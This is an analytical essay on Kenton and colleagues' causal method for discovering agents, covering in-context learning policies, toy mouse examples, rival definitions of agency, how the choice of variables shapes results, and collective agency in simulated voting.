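A frozen policy is not an agent just because it can see the cheese. Suppose a mouse with a frozen policy always heads for the square where it sees the cheese. When the cheese moves, the mouse's behaviour changes but its rule doesn't. If p, the probability that it reaches the square it heads for, falls from 0.75 to 0.25, its success rate falls from 75% to 25%, and it never learns to aim for the other square. A good test should therefore include a change that the existing rule does not handle.

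### Policies that learn within an episode

Some frozen policies would pass such a test. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys models whose parameters stay fixed while they learn from their context, the recent observations, actions and rewards they receive as input. The survey covers changes in rewards, in how the world responds to actions, and in what each action does, which are the kinds of change that Kenton and colleagues' test requires.

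Such a model's policy is fixed if we define it as a function from the context and current observation to an action, but it changes as the context fills up if we define it as a function from the current observation alone.

Kenton and colleagues' appendix supports the second reading. It describes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards, and whose policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one. They remove the round-one outcomes from the graph and merge the two rounds' mechanisms, which leaves an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. The same derivation works for a frozen model if its context records the earlier rounds. Their conclusion that a learned policy is "in general" not an agent should therefore apply only to policies that can't learn from context.

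On this reading, very simple systems can be agents. Suppose a mouse always repeats its last choice if it found the cheese and switches if it didn't. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, it switches 30% of the time after choosing right and 70% of the time after choosing left, so in the long run it chooses right in 70% of episodes. If q falls to 0.1, it chooses left in 70% of episodes in the long run. If its choice stops affecting its position, it chooses each side half of the time in the long run, for any q strictly between 0 and 1. The arrow from q to the mouse's long-run choices is therefore terminal.

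This mouse finds the cheese only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the best policy, so it violates the assumption of optimal play. The method would still detect it as an agent, even though the mouse predicts nothing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the related point that behavioural tests can't determine how a system represents or computes its predictions.

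A particular model has to be tested to see whether it adapts well enough. Run and Ding warn that a high average reward, or success on new tasks, does not show that a model can adapt to a change, since outdated context can mislead it. They recommend measuring how well it recovers after the change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports such a test on Centaur, a language model that imitates participants in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and after trial 50 the better option became the worse one. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from that option, and in some runs it never switched. This result is little evidence about models trained to maximise reward, but it shows that having a context does not guarantee adaptation.

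The experimenter also has to decide what persists between episodes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* argues that a frozen model with a temporary context is not a continual learner, because nothing it works out lasts. But an external memory can carry notes from one episode to the next without changing the model's parameters. The same model could therefore pass or fail the test depending on whether the experimenter clears that memory after each episode.

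### Compression and optimisation

Kenton and colleagues compare their definition with several others. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if assuming it pursues an objective makes its behaviour easier to compress. Applying this definition requires only a record of what the system does. But the mouse's policy is a single bit, left or right, and assuming an objective cannot compress it further. Orseau's definition can also count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock behaves exactly as an agent trying to block the flow would. Changing the width of the pipe distinguishes the rock from such an agent.

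In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one in which part of the universe moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition doesn't distinguish the agent from its environment. Flint also suggests checking whether someone could redirect the system towards a different target, but intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome, so this test doesn't identify the decisions either. Terminal arrows do identify them, because they show which mechanism responds and for what purpose.

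*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to any definition of agency based on what a system can do and argues for examining the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' test avoids part of this objection by changing how the world works instead of only observing the system. But it still treats the system as a black box, so the mouse with the one-line rule passes.

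### How the choice of variables affects the result

The method takes a list of variables as given, and different lists can give different agents. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
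| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses Kenton and colleagues' work to argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on an arbitrary choice of variables. It argues the same about the system's boundary, its goals and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For the thermometer, "arbitrary" seems too strong, because the three models describe one design process in different amounts of detail and their predictions don't conflict for any experiment. But Kenton and colleagues accept that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds an agent.

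They also give rules that limit the choice. The experimenter must know how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another. The second rule excludes models that contain both a set of measurements and their mean. It also makes it hard to include utilities as variables. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of one agent that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. Each agent's utility determines the other's, so nobody can set them separately. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat utilities as functions of the variables rather than as variables in the graph.

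In a comment on the original paper, Leventov questioned its claim to identify agents empirically. The abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Mechanism arrows can still correct mistakes in models that people already use. Kenton and colleagues re-examine a proposal for a content recommender that maximises predicted clicks, based on a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. An earlier analysis of the game graph had concluded that this system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the user model is learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the model, and then the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to its own influence on people's opinions. The game graph can't show this because the arrow runs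 between mechanisms.

### Decisions without a boundary

The method identifies decisions and utilities and groups them into agents. It also identifies each decision's inputs and outputs, since arrows into the decision show what information is available and arrows out show what the decision affects. But the method does not show which parts of the world are inside the agent. In the mouse's graph, the Markov blanket of the decision D is X, the mouse's position, so a boundary drawn there would separate the mouse's choice from its body.

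The method also can't find a creature in raw data. In Lenia or the Game of Life, every cell follows a fixed rule, and changing one cell's rule doesn't change any other's. There are no arrows between mechanisms, so the method would find no agents among the cells, even when they form lifelike patterns.

Describing the cells at a higher level may not help to identify an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues study when a simplified causal model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one, meaning that matching interventions on their mechanisms give matching results. Any variable counts as an agent with a constant utility, so they call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour changes in at least one altered world. They prove that if the detailed mechanisms behind a high-level variable never respond to other mechanisms, that variable can't be a non-trivial agent. The proof assumes that each high-level mechanism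 can be produced by some detailed intervention, and that the simplified model keeps all the detail in the variable's inputs. To find an agent in an automaton, an analyst would therefore have to discard some of that detail or, as with the mouse that repeats successful choices, treat part of the creature's memory as its policy.

Abstraction does help when the detailed model already contains agents. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is the critic's prediction, so neither's utility is the reward itself. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the whole system could also be seen as one agent pursuing reward, but gave no formal argument. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this single-agent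 model is a valid abstraction.

They also measured how well a group can be described as one agent. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. The predictions had 89% less error than a baseline that assumed nothing had changed when countries used median voting, and 95% less when they used a voting system that makes citizens pay for their effect on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline. Some of that error must come from the random choice of citizen, which no model of the country could predict, so the result overstates how far those countries are from acting as agents.
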